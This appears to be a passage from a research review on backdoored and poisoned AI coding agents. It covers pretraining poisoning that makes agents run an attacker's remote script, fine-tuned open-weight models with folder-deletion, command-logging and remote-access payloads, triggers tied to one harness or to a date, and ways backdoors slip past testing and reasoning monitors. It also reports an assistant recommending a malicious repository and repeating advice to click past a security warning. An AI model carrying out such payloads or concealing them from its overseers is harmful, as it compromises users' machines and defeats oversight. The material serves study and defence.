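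The drop from 100% may also overstate how much the newer models improved. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same prompts again about two months later, its rate was 50.0%. They suggest OpenAI may have updated the model. Part of GPT-4o's drop could also be chance, because a hosted model's answers vary somewhat between runs and the selection favoured prompts on which all four models happened to fail the first time. The second GPT-4o result is probably a fairer baseline, and four of the seven newer models came within seven percentage points of it.

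Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely by refusing. On the 637 prompts that all seven models completed, the difference between it and GPT-5 was no longer statistically significant.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. These general safety filters look for harmful content, and a program that contacts a scam site may look like any other program that contacts a website. Giving GPT-4o web search and telling it to check its addresses lowered its rate of malicious programs from 50.0% to 29.4%. Chen and colleagues recommend checking every address in generated code against scam databases. This would catch known scams, though a two-month-old domain like the one in the theft might not be on a list yet. The audit found 62 live scam sites that the maintainers of one major blocklist then added.

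### Search results in 2026

The newest models in Chen's study date from 2025, and current ones could do much better on the same prompts. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns search, which was also the more likely route in the wallet theft. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by the browser security company Island, describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities or connect it to other services.

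Island asked Claude Code to find a free add-on for writing video prompts and explain how to install it. In one run, Claude Code found a harmless repository and a malicious one. It recommended the harmless one, but it also offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attacker's instructions, including how to click past a security warning. In other runs, it recognised the malicious repository and refused to recommend it. When asked for a free tool to connect an agent to Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious repository as their top choice.

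These few examples show that in July 2026, more than a year and a half after the theft, assistants could still mistake an attacker's documentation for genuine documentation. They don't measure how often this happens.

In these examples, a person would still have had to download and run the file. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* reports a further test in which Claude Code itself copied a malicious repository to a test machine and downloaded the files, then detected suspicious signs and stopped before running them. Island's researchers caution that this doesn't show how reliably coding agents would detect such an attack.

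### The step an agent would remove

The path from ChatGPT's output to the theft was short:

suggestion → acceptance → execution → theft

There was no release, and the scammers didn't have to find a vulnerable program, because the script sent them the key. Harm can therefore be immediate without an agent. In this case it was immediate because the payload worked on its first successful run.

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) distinguishes tests of whether a model declines to write malicious software from tests of whether it leaves exploitable bugs in code written for an ordinary request. The wallet script fits neither category exactly, because the trader made an ordinary request and got malicious software. Looking for a latent flaw in the script would miss the problem, since the script did exactly what the scammer who designed the API wanted.

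The trader had to copy the script out of the chat and run it. A coding agent with shell access could write and run the same script in the same task, subject to any permission checks the harness applies.

An agent would also take over the debugging. The trader's script failed more than once, and each failure was a chance to reread the code and ask why it needed a private key. An agent can read the error, edit the script and rerun it without showing the user anything until the script works.

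The agent would still have to ask the user for the private key unless it was stored in a file that the agent's account could read, in which case the script could load it from there. Some users would become suspicious when asked, but others would paste the key in, as the trader did.

This trader ran the script themselves, so letting an agent run it would not have removed any protection. We can't infer from one victim how often people stop in time, because those who notice the problem lose nothing and rarely make the news. But most developers with the code-generation tool in Oh and colleagues' experiment also ran the suggested code before moving on, and running a script like this one, even as a test, triggers the attack.

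Whether harm is immediate thus depends on the payload, while execution privileges determine whether a person has to take part:

| Payload | A person runs the code | An agent runs the code |
|---|---|---|
| Latent flaw, such as weak encryption | Harm waits for release, discovery and exploitation | The same |
| Code that harms on first run, such as the wallet script | Harm when the person runs it | Harm when the agent runs it, possibly during a routine test |

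The attack in the bottom right cell is easier to carry out than the examples of poisoned tool calls suggest. Coding agents often run the code they have just written to see if it works, so an attacker wouldn't need a model that has learned to issue a malicious command, which Hu and colleagues tried to create by poisoning web text. A model that writes one malicious address into an otherwise normal script could be enough, because the agent would then run the script to test it.

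## Poisoned web text that makes an agent run a remote script

The scammers behind the wallet theft probably reached ChatGPT through live search, so that case can't show whether planted training data would have worked as well. Hu and colleagues tested this directly in October 2026. They trained small agents from scratch, poisoning only the web text used in the first stage of training. When a request contained a certain kind of file path, their largest agent responded about half the time with a command to download and run the attacker's script.

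### What the attacker controls

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use much smaller, better-guarded sets of examples to turn it into an assistant or an agent. The attacker in this experiment can only add documents to the pretraining text. They don't know the model's design, how the developer will post-train it, or which chat template it will use (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's). They also can't choose when in training the model sees their documents. This attacker is much weaker than the one in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), who trains a backdoor into a model and then releases it.

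The payload is a single shell command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and immediately runs it. Plenty of legitimate software installs this way, so the command wouldn't look very strange in a terminal.

The model only has to memorise the command and the address, because the script stays on the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again, for example by leaving a harmless one there for months and then replacing it with one that copies passwords. The attackers in the autocomplete experiments had to choose a flaw before training began and couldn't change it afterwards.

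Relying on one fixed address is also a weakness. The attacker has to publish it in the poison documents long before anyone uses the model and keep control of it the whole time. A defender who finds the address can block it or ask the hosting company to take it down. A takedown would disable the backdoor in every copy of the model at once, unless the attacker regained control of the address.

### Stating a false rule or showing a conversation

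Hu's team wrote the poison in two ways. One is a demonstration, which imitates a chat where the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. This design comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the first paper to test whether pretraining poison survives clean post-training. Because the attacker doesn't know which chat template the developer will use, Hu's team used 32 public templates and left out the one their own agents would use.

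A declaration looks like an ordinary technical document, such as a changelog or a forum answer, and contains no conversation. It states as a fact that the trigger calls for the payload. In one of the team's examples, a note attached to a code change describes a routine infrastructure fix and mentions the payload as an installation step. The idea comes from earlier research in which models trained on documents that stated a false fact then acted as if it were true.

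A language model wrote both kinds of document, covering 10,000 topics in dozens of styles. The documents had almost nothing in common except the trigger and the payload.

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. With ordinary file paths as the trigger, the largest model's Pass@32 after all training was 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the many clean conversations in post-training overwrite a learned way of replying, while nothing in post-training contradicts a false belief about what a particular folder requires. They didn't test this explanation.

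The result is a problem for anyone who filters training data. Chat transcripts are fairly easy to search for, but declarations are harder to filter out because they resemble the genuine technical documentation that developers want their models to learn from.

### Rare strings and ordinary paths

The rare trigger is a string of unusual characters that doesn't occur in normal text. The ordinary trigger is any file path that contains the name of a particular AI company. People at that company would type such paths at work, so an attacker can also use the trigger to target them, much as Schuster's team used copyright notices and developers' names to target victims in their attack.

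The model learned the general pattern, not just a list of paths. After the first stage of post-training, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.0% on paths that did not appear in the poison and 92.2% on paths that did.

### From raw model to command-line agent

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each read 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens. Clean post-training then had three stages:

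1. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer requests. About half of the main examples involved a terminal.
2. Preference training on pairs of answers taught it to favour the safer one.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

These are the results for declarations after all three stages. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

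| Model size | Ordinary path, Pass@32 | Ordinary path, one attempt | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |

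With both triggers, the attack worked better on larger models, but results varied a lot between runs. Two models of 1.7 billion parameters, trained with the same recipe and amount of poison, ended up at 24.4% and 83.5%, so chance in training matters a great deal at that size.

Clean post-training made the backdoor more effective. For the largest model and the ordinary path, average Pass@32 was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. A raw model doesn't know how to take part in an agent's conversation. Once clean examples had taught it to answer requests with commands, it could act on the false rule it had already learned. A company that tests the raw model for backdoors could therefore miss one. After pretraining, one of the three runs produced the payload on only 1.3% of prompts, but every run finished at 87.9% or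 above.

### What 92.7% means for a single attempt

To measure Pass@32 for the ordinary trigger, Hu and colleagues took 995 requests and had the model answer each one 32 times. If a given request has probability p of producing the payload in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one payload in 32 attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^32

If p were the same for every request, a Pass@32 of 92.7% would require p to be about 8%. If some requests trigger the backdoor more easily than others, the average p must be higher, because further payloads from a request that has already produced one don't raise Pass@32. The average success rate per attempt is therefore at least about 8% and could be as high as 92.7%.

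The measured average, given in the paper's appendix, was 50.9%. About 7% of requests never produced the payload, whereas practically all would have produced it at least once if each had carried a 50.9% chance every time. Some requests therefore almost never triggered the backdoor, while many others must have triggered it most of the time.

The rare string's successes were also concentrated in a few prompts. Its Pass@32 of 10.5% implies a success rate of at least about 0.35% per attempt, and the measured rate was 1.8%. Prompts that produced the payload at least once did so in about 17% of attempts.

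A deployed agent may well meet the trigger many times, as Hu's team argue, but mostly in different requests, not 32 repeats of one. The rate for one attempt is more useful because it directly gives the expected number of payloads. If a thousand users each made one request like those in the test, the largest model would produce about 509 payloads with the ordinary path and 18 with the rare string.

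### Commands written, with no machine compromised

The paper's summary describes agents that execute the attacker's commands on a user's machine, but the success rates are based only on what the models wrote. To check that the commands weren't garbled, the researchers had another language model judge a sample from the declaration-based models. It judged that 98.5% of the ordinary-path payloads and 93.7% of the rare-string payloads would work if pasted into a shell.

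The experiment therefore covers the step from trigger to tool call, but not the later steps of permission and effect. A sandbox or a command check might still have stopped the payload. The agents also trained on single-turn tasks, so we don't know how the backdoor would behave over the hundreds of tool calls in a real session.

The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the researchers tested them on different kinds of request. The ordinary paths appeared in setup requests, including one published example with an explicit instruction to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a sensible response to that request, so the backdoor only has to supply the wrong address, much as the scammers' documentation did in the wallet theft.

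The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and the researchers had removed any task that involved downloading or installing. To produce the payload, the agent had to abandon the obvious answer. Some of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks, and measuring how much would require testing both triggers on the same ones.

### Would a developer notice the backdoor?

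Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the backdoor. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the payload on a standard set of 300 terminal requests without a trigger. The researchers also reran the tasks that had used a rare string as the trigger, with the string removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, and the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs.

Poisoning didn't make the models noticeably worse either. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on a group of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. After all training, those poisoned with declarations picked the right program to run in 67.2% of terminal tasks, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model. They matched the reference command exactly in 11.5% of tasks, and the unpoisoned model did in 11.9%. Exact matches undercount correct answers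 because many tasks have more than one correct command, but these are still weak agents by the standards of 2026.

Hu and colleagues report no matching control for the ordinary paths, which would be a setup request with another company's name in the path. A model that learned the rule too broadly might produce the payload for many setup requests, which would put more users at risk but also make the backdoor much easier to find.

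### How many documents the attack needs

A 0.1% share of the corpus is 100 million tokens. The paper equates 50,000 documents with 0.01% of the corpus, so this share would be about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. A language model can write that many cheaply, as one did for this experiment, but publishing them all where a crawler will collect them takes more work.

The researchers tried smaller amounts on the largest model, using declarations and the rare string, with one training run for each amount:

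| Poison documents | Share of tokens | Pass@32 after all training | One attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The top row comes from the most successful of the three main runs, so it somewhat exaggerates the drop. With 2,500 documents, the agent produced the payload on 14 of 1,000 prompts, compared with none when the trigger was absent. The backdoor was present, but it appeared in only about one attempt in 1,400. The smallest amount of poison was also more effective than an amount 20 times larger, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

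Their other small runs are just as uneven. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 20.8% for the rare string with 50,000 documents in a smaller corpus, though models of that size had averaged 4.0% with ten times as many. With 2,500 documents and the ordinary path, the rate after full training was 0% in both of the smaller models. The researchers did not test that combination on the largest model, where the attack is strongest. With 250 documents, the final rate was 0% in all five combinations of model size and trigger they tried.

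That last result seems to conflict with an earlier finding. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. One hundred documents were not enough at any model size. If success depends on the number of documents rather than their share, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because the attacker has more places to put the same number of documents.

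But the backdoor in that experiment only made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers measured it before any post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says in its summary that it remains unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviour such as backdooring code.

The two studies also used more similar amounts of poisoned text than their document counts suggest. The documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The 2,500 shorter documents in Hu's smallest successful run contained about 500,000. Yet the poisoned text produced reliable gibberish in raw models and a rare, barely measurable payload in a finished agent. This is probably partly because gibberish is easier to learn, since any nonsense will do, while an agent has to reproduce one exact address.

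Poisoning a modern training run would be much harder if success depended on the poisoned documents' share of the training data rather than their number. If an attacker needed 0.1% of Mellum 2's 10.6 trillion tokens, they would have to plant about 53 million documents of the length Hu's team used. If success depends on the number, 500,000 might still be enough. The evidence from Souly and colleagues favours the number, but they tested simpler behaviour, and Hu's smaller runs are too noisy to settle the question.

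### Getting planted text past the filters

Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb after its creators had already filtered it, so every poison document was certain to reach the model. A real attacker would have no such guarantee. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a public web page would end up in a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

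- 3.4% of the crawled pages they examined had comments.
- 71.9% of planted comments were still there after software had extracted the plain text from the page.
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for form, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%. The researchers replaced comments in stored copies of pages, rather than posting on real sites, and ran the altered pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the 5.5% for poisoned pages. The filters were mostly rejecting ordinary low-quality pages, and few rejections were due to the poison.

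At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. Getting 2,500 would take about 1.9 million attempts, and 500,000 would take roughly 380 million. An attacker could cut the last figure to about 13 million by trying only pages that have comments, but someone would probably notice 13 million comments carrying the same web address. The two smaller targets look much more achievable with automated posting.

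The real chance of success may be lower still. In a related sample, only about 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the study didn't test live sites' spam filters. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words and sat inside pages about something else. Hu's poisoned documents were longer and complete, and nobody has shown that comments could produce the same backdoor.

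Besides posting comments, attackers can publish their own pages and repositories, as the wallet scammers did. Advertising doesn't work, because crawlers that store a page's original code don't capture the text of the ads. Zhang and colleagues considered Wikipedia, where earlier research had found that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of the text just before the site's regular data exports. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of their training set, so this route alone could have poisoned up to 0.27% of it. That estimate is now out of date, because Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues.

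Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, as Alibaba's Qwen team did. Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages with GPT-4o-mini. Plain false claims survived in 65.3% of documents, a made-up trigger word in 6.7%, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. Rewriting would probably remove most copies of Hu's rare string, but it might well keep a false statement about what a folder needs, since that reads like any other technical claim. The attacker's exact address would also have to survive, and Graf and colleagues didn't test addresses.

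### Does clean post-training usually remove the poison?

Earlier results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens for models of up to 7 billion parameters to plant four behaviours. Three persisted through clean post-training: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and favouring one product or false fact over another. The fourth, obeying harmful requests, did not. Gibberish persisted even when 0.001% of tokens were poisoned.

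Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This attack therefore mostly failed to survive post-training, although Hu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that pretraining poison does survive it. The fine-tuning had an unusual advantage because its examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would include such examples only by luck.

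Findings on model size also conflict. Graf and colleagues used trigger-free poison that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, models of every size shifted towards the favoured company by 19 to 21 percentage points before fine-tuning. After clean fine-tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in a 65-million-parameter model and 2.6 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Clean training removed more of the poison's effect from larger models, whereas Hu's backdoor grew stronger with size.

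One possible explanation is that post-training removes backdoors that affect the behaviour it trains. Safety training mostly teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, so it would overwrite a backdoor that makes the model obey them. Ordinary chat examples may similarly correct a bias that affects everyday answers. A backdoor that depends on a rare trigger is more likely to survive, because clean data almost never contains the trigger. This explanation fits most of the results, but it doesn't explain why product preferences persisted in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained.

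If the explanation is right, Hu's post-training may have been a weak test of whether the backdoor persists, because the safety examples came from a dataset of chat conversations. A developer could instead include many examples in which an agent asked to set up software refuses to run a script from an address it can't verify. That might weaken the backdoor even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, and it would be cheap to test on the existing models.

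### Frontier models, mid-training and tailored payloads

The models behind commercial coding agents are orders of magnitude larger than Hu's largest model. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack got stronger at each step up in size. That is uncertain, since they tested only three sizes and Graf's experiment showed the opposite trend. A more capable agent may also be better at recognising a suspicious command. In the test that Techzine reported, Claude Code downloaded a malicious repository but stopped before running anything in it. A backdoor could override that caution, but Hu's experiment can't show whether it would, because the models were probably too weak to show much caution even without a backdoor.

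The experiment also left out mid-training, which many developers now add between pretraining and post-training to train the model on a higher proportion of high-quality data. Mid-training could dilute the poison, or it could strengthen it if the developer's filters classified the fake changelogs and manuals as good technical writing and gave them more weight.

The payload was the same command every time. Hu and colleagues didn't test commands that adapt to the machine the agent is working on, or a backdoor that makes an agent write a different subtle flaw into each codebase. Either behaviour may be much harder to teach through planted web pages, because the model would have to work out what to write instead of recalling a memorised string. The second kind of backdoor would also be slower to exploit, since the attacker would again have to wait for the code to be released and then find the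 flaw, but defenders would have no single address to search for or block.

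## Poisoned downloadable models in real coding tools

The attacker in Hu's experiment could only publish text and hope that a developer trained on enough of it. An attacker who publishes a finished model doesn't have to get past crawlers, filters or anyone else's post-training. Many developers release open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Other people fine-tune these models and upload their own versions to sites such as Hugging Face. Users can run these versions in an ordinary coding harness on their own computer, with the same privileges as a commercial model.

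### From BadAgent to Kerkoporta

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) planted what they believed were the first backdoors in language-model agents. They fine-tuned three open models for three tasks: operating a Linux computer, navigating websites and shopping online. Half of the training examples contained a trigger followed by an action the attacker chose, such as downloading and running a malicious program. In tests, the trigger caused the attacker's action at least 85% of the time, and the action never occurred without it.

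Those tasks were short, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. Syros and colleagues used their method, Kerkoporta, to test whether such an attack would work on current models that reason before they act, over long coding sessions, in harnesses that people use.

The attack targeted the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which are small enough to run on ordinary personal hardware. The attacker controls all of the fine-tuning, chooses the trigger and the payload, and publishes the model, but then loses control of it. They can't choose who downloads it or which harness those people use. They can study the harnesses in advance, though, because anyone who connects a local model to Claude Code or Codex can record everything the harness sends it.

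### Training the backdoor in

The researchers first had a much larger Qwen3.5 model solve about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code and recorded each session. They then altered copies of some of these sessions. At a point where the agent receives a tool's result, such as a list of files, they inserted the trigger into the result and changed the agent's next step to include the payload. They paired each altered session with a version that had no trigger or payload, in which the agent continued its task. Fine-tuning on the mixture taught the smaller models to do ordinary coding work and to respond to the trigger. The paired versions taught them to react to the trigger itself and not to every list of files.

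This first stage made the models worse at coding. The second stage used reinforcement learning to reward the poisoned models for solving coding tasks, so nothing pushed them to drop the backdoor.

The team tried three payloads. One deletes the agent's working folder, which also ends the user's task. Another changes a settings file so that the computer sends the attacker every command later typed in its terminal. The third opens a connection through which the attacker can control the machine. The last two run alongside the user's task, so the agent can finish the task and report on it as usual.

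### Success on unfamiliar projects

To test the models, the researchers hid the trigger in five public GitHub projects not used in training, either as a file name or inside a file. They then gave the agent a harmless request, such as summarising the README, 20 times for each project. A trial succeeded if the payload ran and had its intended effect, which is a stricter measure than Hu's count of commands the model wrote. The researchers counted only trials in which the agent came across the trigger, at least 90% of the total.

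The poison rate here is the number of poisoned sessions relative to the number of clean ones. These are the average success rates:

| Payload | 4 billion, 25% poison | 4 billion, 50% poison | 9 billion, 25% poison | 9 billion, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working folder | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Send later commands to the attacker | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open a connection for the attacker | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

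On tasks like those used in training, the success rate was between 85.9% and 100% even at the lower poison rate. Studies that test a backdoor only on familiar tasks may therefore overstate how well it would work on a victim's own code.

Results also varied widely between projects. At the 25% rate, the smaller model produced none of the three payloads in one project but produced them in at least 90% of trials in another. With only five projects, a different selection could have changed the averages quite a bit. Results were more consistent at the higher rate, and model size made no clear difference at either rate.

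Eleven of the twelve combinations of model, payload and poison rate never produced the payload without the trigger. The exception was the larger model with the connection payload at the 50% poison rate, which produced it in a quarter of the trigger-free trials in one project. A user who noticed this might well have exposed the attack.

Syros and colleagues left out sessions in which a person intervenes, for example by approving commands. Their results therefore apply to users who let the agent act on its own, and the real risk depends a lot on how many users do this.

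### Would the poisoned model look worse?

The researchers compared the models on two sets of agent tasks. TerminalBench-Lite asks the agent to complete tasks in a terminal, and SWE-bench Verified asks it to fix real problems in Python projects. The table gives average scores for models with the second payload at the 50% poison rate.

| Stage | 4 billion, terminal | 4 billion, SWE-bench | 9 billion, terminal | 9 billion, SWE-bench |
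|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.0% | 42.9% | 40.9% | 54.3% |
| After backdoor training | 24.1% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 47.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 36.5% | 47.3% |

The smaller model ended up better than the original at terminal work and two points worse on SWE-bench. Someone choosing a small local model could easily have preferred it. Reinforcement learning barely changed the backdoor's success rate, which went from 94.8% to 96.2%.

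Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. For the larger model, this is true only if we ignore runs that hit the time limit. It then scored 57.9% on SWE-bench, compared with 59.2% for the original. Its score across all runs didn't recover at all, because backdoor training had made its sessions longer and doubled the number of SWE-bench runs that timed out, from 46 to 92. A user waiting for an answer would count a timeout as a failure, so the larger model would probably have seemed worse than the original. However, an attacker could spend as long as they like improving the model and then publish the best version.

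### What the model's reasoning gives away

Both models write out their reasoning before they act. In the poisoned training sessions, this reasoning mentioned the trigger before the payload and referred to the payload again afterwards. When the researchers removed these remarks, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one.

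A working Kerkoporta model writes in its reasoning, in plain language, that it has noticed a trigger and is about to act on it. A person or program that reads this before the harness runs the command could stop the attack. The final message won't help them detect it, because it mentions only the user's task. Reading the reasoning after the command has run would only explain what happened.

Harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove a model is safe, though. When trained without the acknowledgements, the larger model still succeeded in 60.9% of trials on familiar tasks, compared with 1.6% for the smaller one. Larger models may therefore depend less on the acknowledgements, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Syros and colleagues also cite research in which poisoned models produced the attacker's output while their reasoning looked completely benign. Kerkoporta's attacker could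 probably adopt similar methods, but training would be more complicated.

### Three harnesses

The researchers had recorded the training sessions in Claude Code. They then ran the same poisoned models in Codex and in Pi, an open-source harness, without changing the models. These are the success rates on the five unfamiliar projects:

| Harness | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
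| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Syros and colleagues attribute the lower figures for Codex to how it runs shell commands. Claude Code and Pi give the model a simple tool for this, while Codex's tool requires commands in a different form. The backdoor often failed to activate with that form, but when it did activate, the payload was nearly always correct. A harness with an unusual interface might therefore offer some accidental protection. An attacker could remove that protection by including sessions from several harnesses in the training data.

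Attackers can also restrict a backdoor to a single harness. In another experiment, the team trained models to respond to the trigger only when the harness offered a tool exclusive to Claude Code. With that tool available, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger one. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi.

This makes the backdoor much harder to find by testing. A security team could run the model in its own test harness with the exact trigger and see nothing wrong. To have any chance of finding the backdoor, the team would need to test the model with the same harness and tools that developers will use.

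### Triggers that arrive on their own

Kerkoporta's attacker still has to get the trigger into the text the victim's agent reads. They might add it to a public library or project template that many people copy, or choose a trigger that the harness supplies.

A small demonstration in August 2026 used a date as the trigger for a poisoned model. The harness OpenCode includes the date in its prompt, and on the chosen date the model responded with a harmless command, which OpenCode ran because automatic approval was on. The blog post *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026) describes a more systematic test, published in March 2026, of a tool-using model whose backdoor activated when the system date reached 2026. The backdoor succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, with false triggers on 0.7% of earlier dates.

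A date trigger, like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, reaches the model without the attacker's help. It would also activate every copy at about the same time, which could do a lot of damage in one day, but other users would quickly learn of the attack from the first reports. A trigger placed in one company's files might go unnoticed for much longer.

### Poisoning an honest developer's agent

In Kerkoporta, the person who trains the model is the attacker. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied how a backdoor could reach an agent whose developer is honest. They tested three points of entry:

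1. The attacker supplies recorded agent sessions as training data, and some of them contain the backdoor.
2. The attacker publishes a poisoned model, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
3. The attacker controls a web page or tool that a stronger "teacher" agent uses while recording sessions for a smaller agent to learn from. Hidden instructions trick the teacher into a harmful action, and the smaller agent learns to copy it.

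Their agents handled customer service for shops and airlines or browsed websites, so this isn't direct evidence about coding. An attack succeeded if the agent sent private information, such as a customer's details, to the attacker's server.

All three routes worked. With 100 poisoned sessions added to about 4,000 clean ones, the customer service agent leaked data in 97.1% of tasks. That rate fell to 1.0% with 80 poisoned sessions and to zero with 40. When 5% of the data was poisoned, attacks succeeded about 99.7% of the time on each of the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and 47.0% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model.

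For the second route, the researchers trained poisoned models further on thousands of clean examples. The customer service agent still leaked data in over 90% of tasks and the web agent in 100%, even though the web agent's clean examples came from the same source as its original training data. The backdoor survived clean training, as it had in *Sleeper Agents* and in Wang and colleagues' simpler agents.

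The third route resembles prompt injection because the hidden instructions also serve as the trigger when the smaller agent is in use. To separate the two, Boisvert and colleagues measured how often the smaller agents obeyed the same instructions without the poisoned training. The training raised the rate from 17% to 100% of tasks for customer service agents, and from 41% to 91.7% for web agents. A prompt injection that usually fails can become one that nearly always works if it gets into the training sessions first.

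In Hu's experiments, ordinary file paths worked far better than rare strings as triggers, but the two appeared in different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Boisvert's team compared triggers on the same web tasks, at a 5% poison rate. A trigger written as natural text succeeded in 98.2% of tasks, while a string of random-looking identifiers of similar length succeeded in 8.4%. These results come from fine-tuning, not pretraining, but they suggest that the type of trigger accounts for much of the gap Hu found.

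### How much access the attacks require

The attackers in these experiments have much more control than someone who plants public code or web text. At Kerkoporta's 50% rate, about a quarter of all the training sessions contained the backdoor, because each poisoned session had a trigger-free counterpart. Hu's team poisoned 0.1% of the text. Someone who can only publish web pages couldn't come close to Kerkoporta's share, write the model's reasoning, or add a second stage of training to repair its performance.

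Poisoning a model doesn't take much equipment. Syros and colleagues used one data-centre graphics processor for fine-tuning and four for reinforcement learning, which a small group could rent. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a simpler version, a Qwen model that steals data when its input contains a passphrase. Getting people to use the model is probably harder. Syros and colleagues kept their models off public sites, so their experiment didn't measure how many people would have downloaded them.

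For a poisoned download, the agent's chain has an extra step at the start:

download → trigger → tool call → permission → effect

Kerkoporta shows that a trigger can produce the attacker's tool call about 90% of the time on unfamiliar projects, and that the command then does what the attacker intended if nothing blocks it. This is stronger evidence for immediate compromise than Hu's experiment, because the payloads took effect on sandboxed machines. But the attack only affects people who run an untrusted model. Someone who uses Claude Code with Anthropic's own model isn't exposed to it unless an attacker compromises Anthropic's training process.

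In Boisvert's third route, the attacker needs only a web page or tool that a teacher agent will visit. Developers increasingly use such agents to collect training sessions without a person watching. The attacker would still have to guess which pages the teacher will use and get the poisoned sessions through any filters. In the web experiment, other models checked whether each session made sense before it entered the training set, and enough poisoned sessions passed for the attack to work.

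### Checking a model before using it

A buyer can start by checking who published the model, which model it was based on, and whether the file is the one the publisher released. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, can confirm that the file is the same. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, the command-line version of Codex has no built-in way to check a model against a known hash, so users must do this themselves. A matching hash rules out tampering after publication, but it doesn't protect users if the publisher is the attacker.

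Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from a backdoor in the weights, which contains no code. An ordinary malware scanner can find the malicious code but not the backdoor.

Microsoft has developed a scanner for backdoors in weights. It uses three properties of the poisoned models that its researchers examined:

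- When prompted with only the special markers from its chat template, a poisoned model tends to repeat parts of the data that planted the backdoor, often including the trigger.
- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable.
- Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact one.

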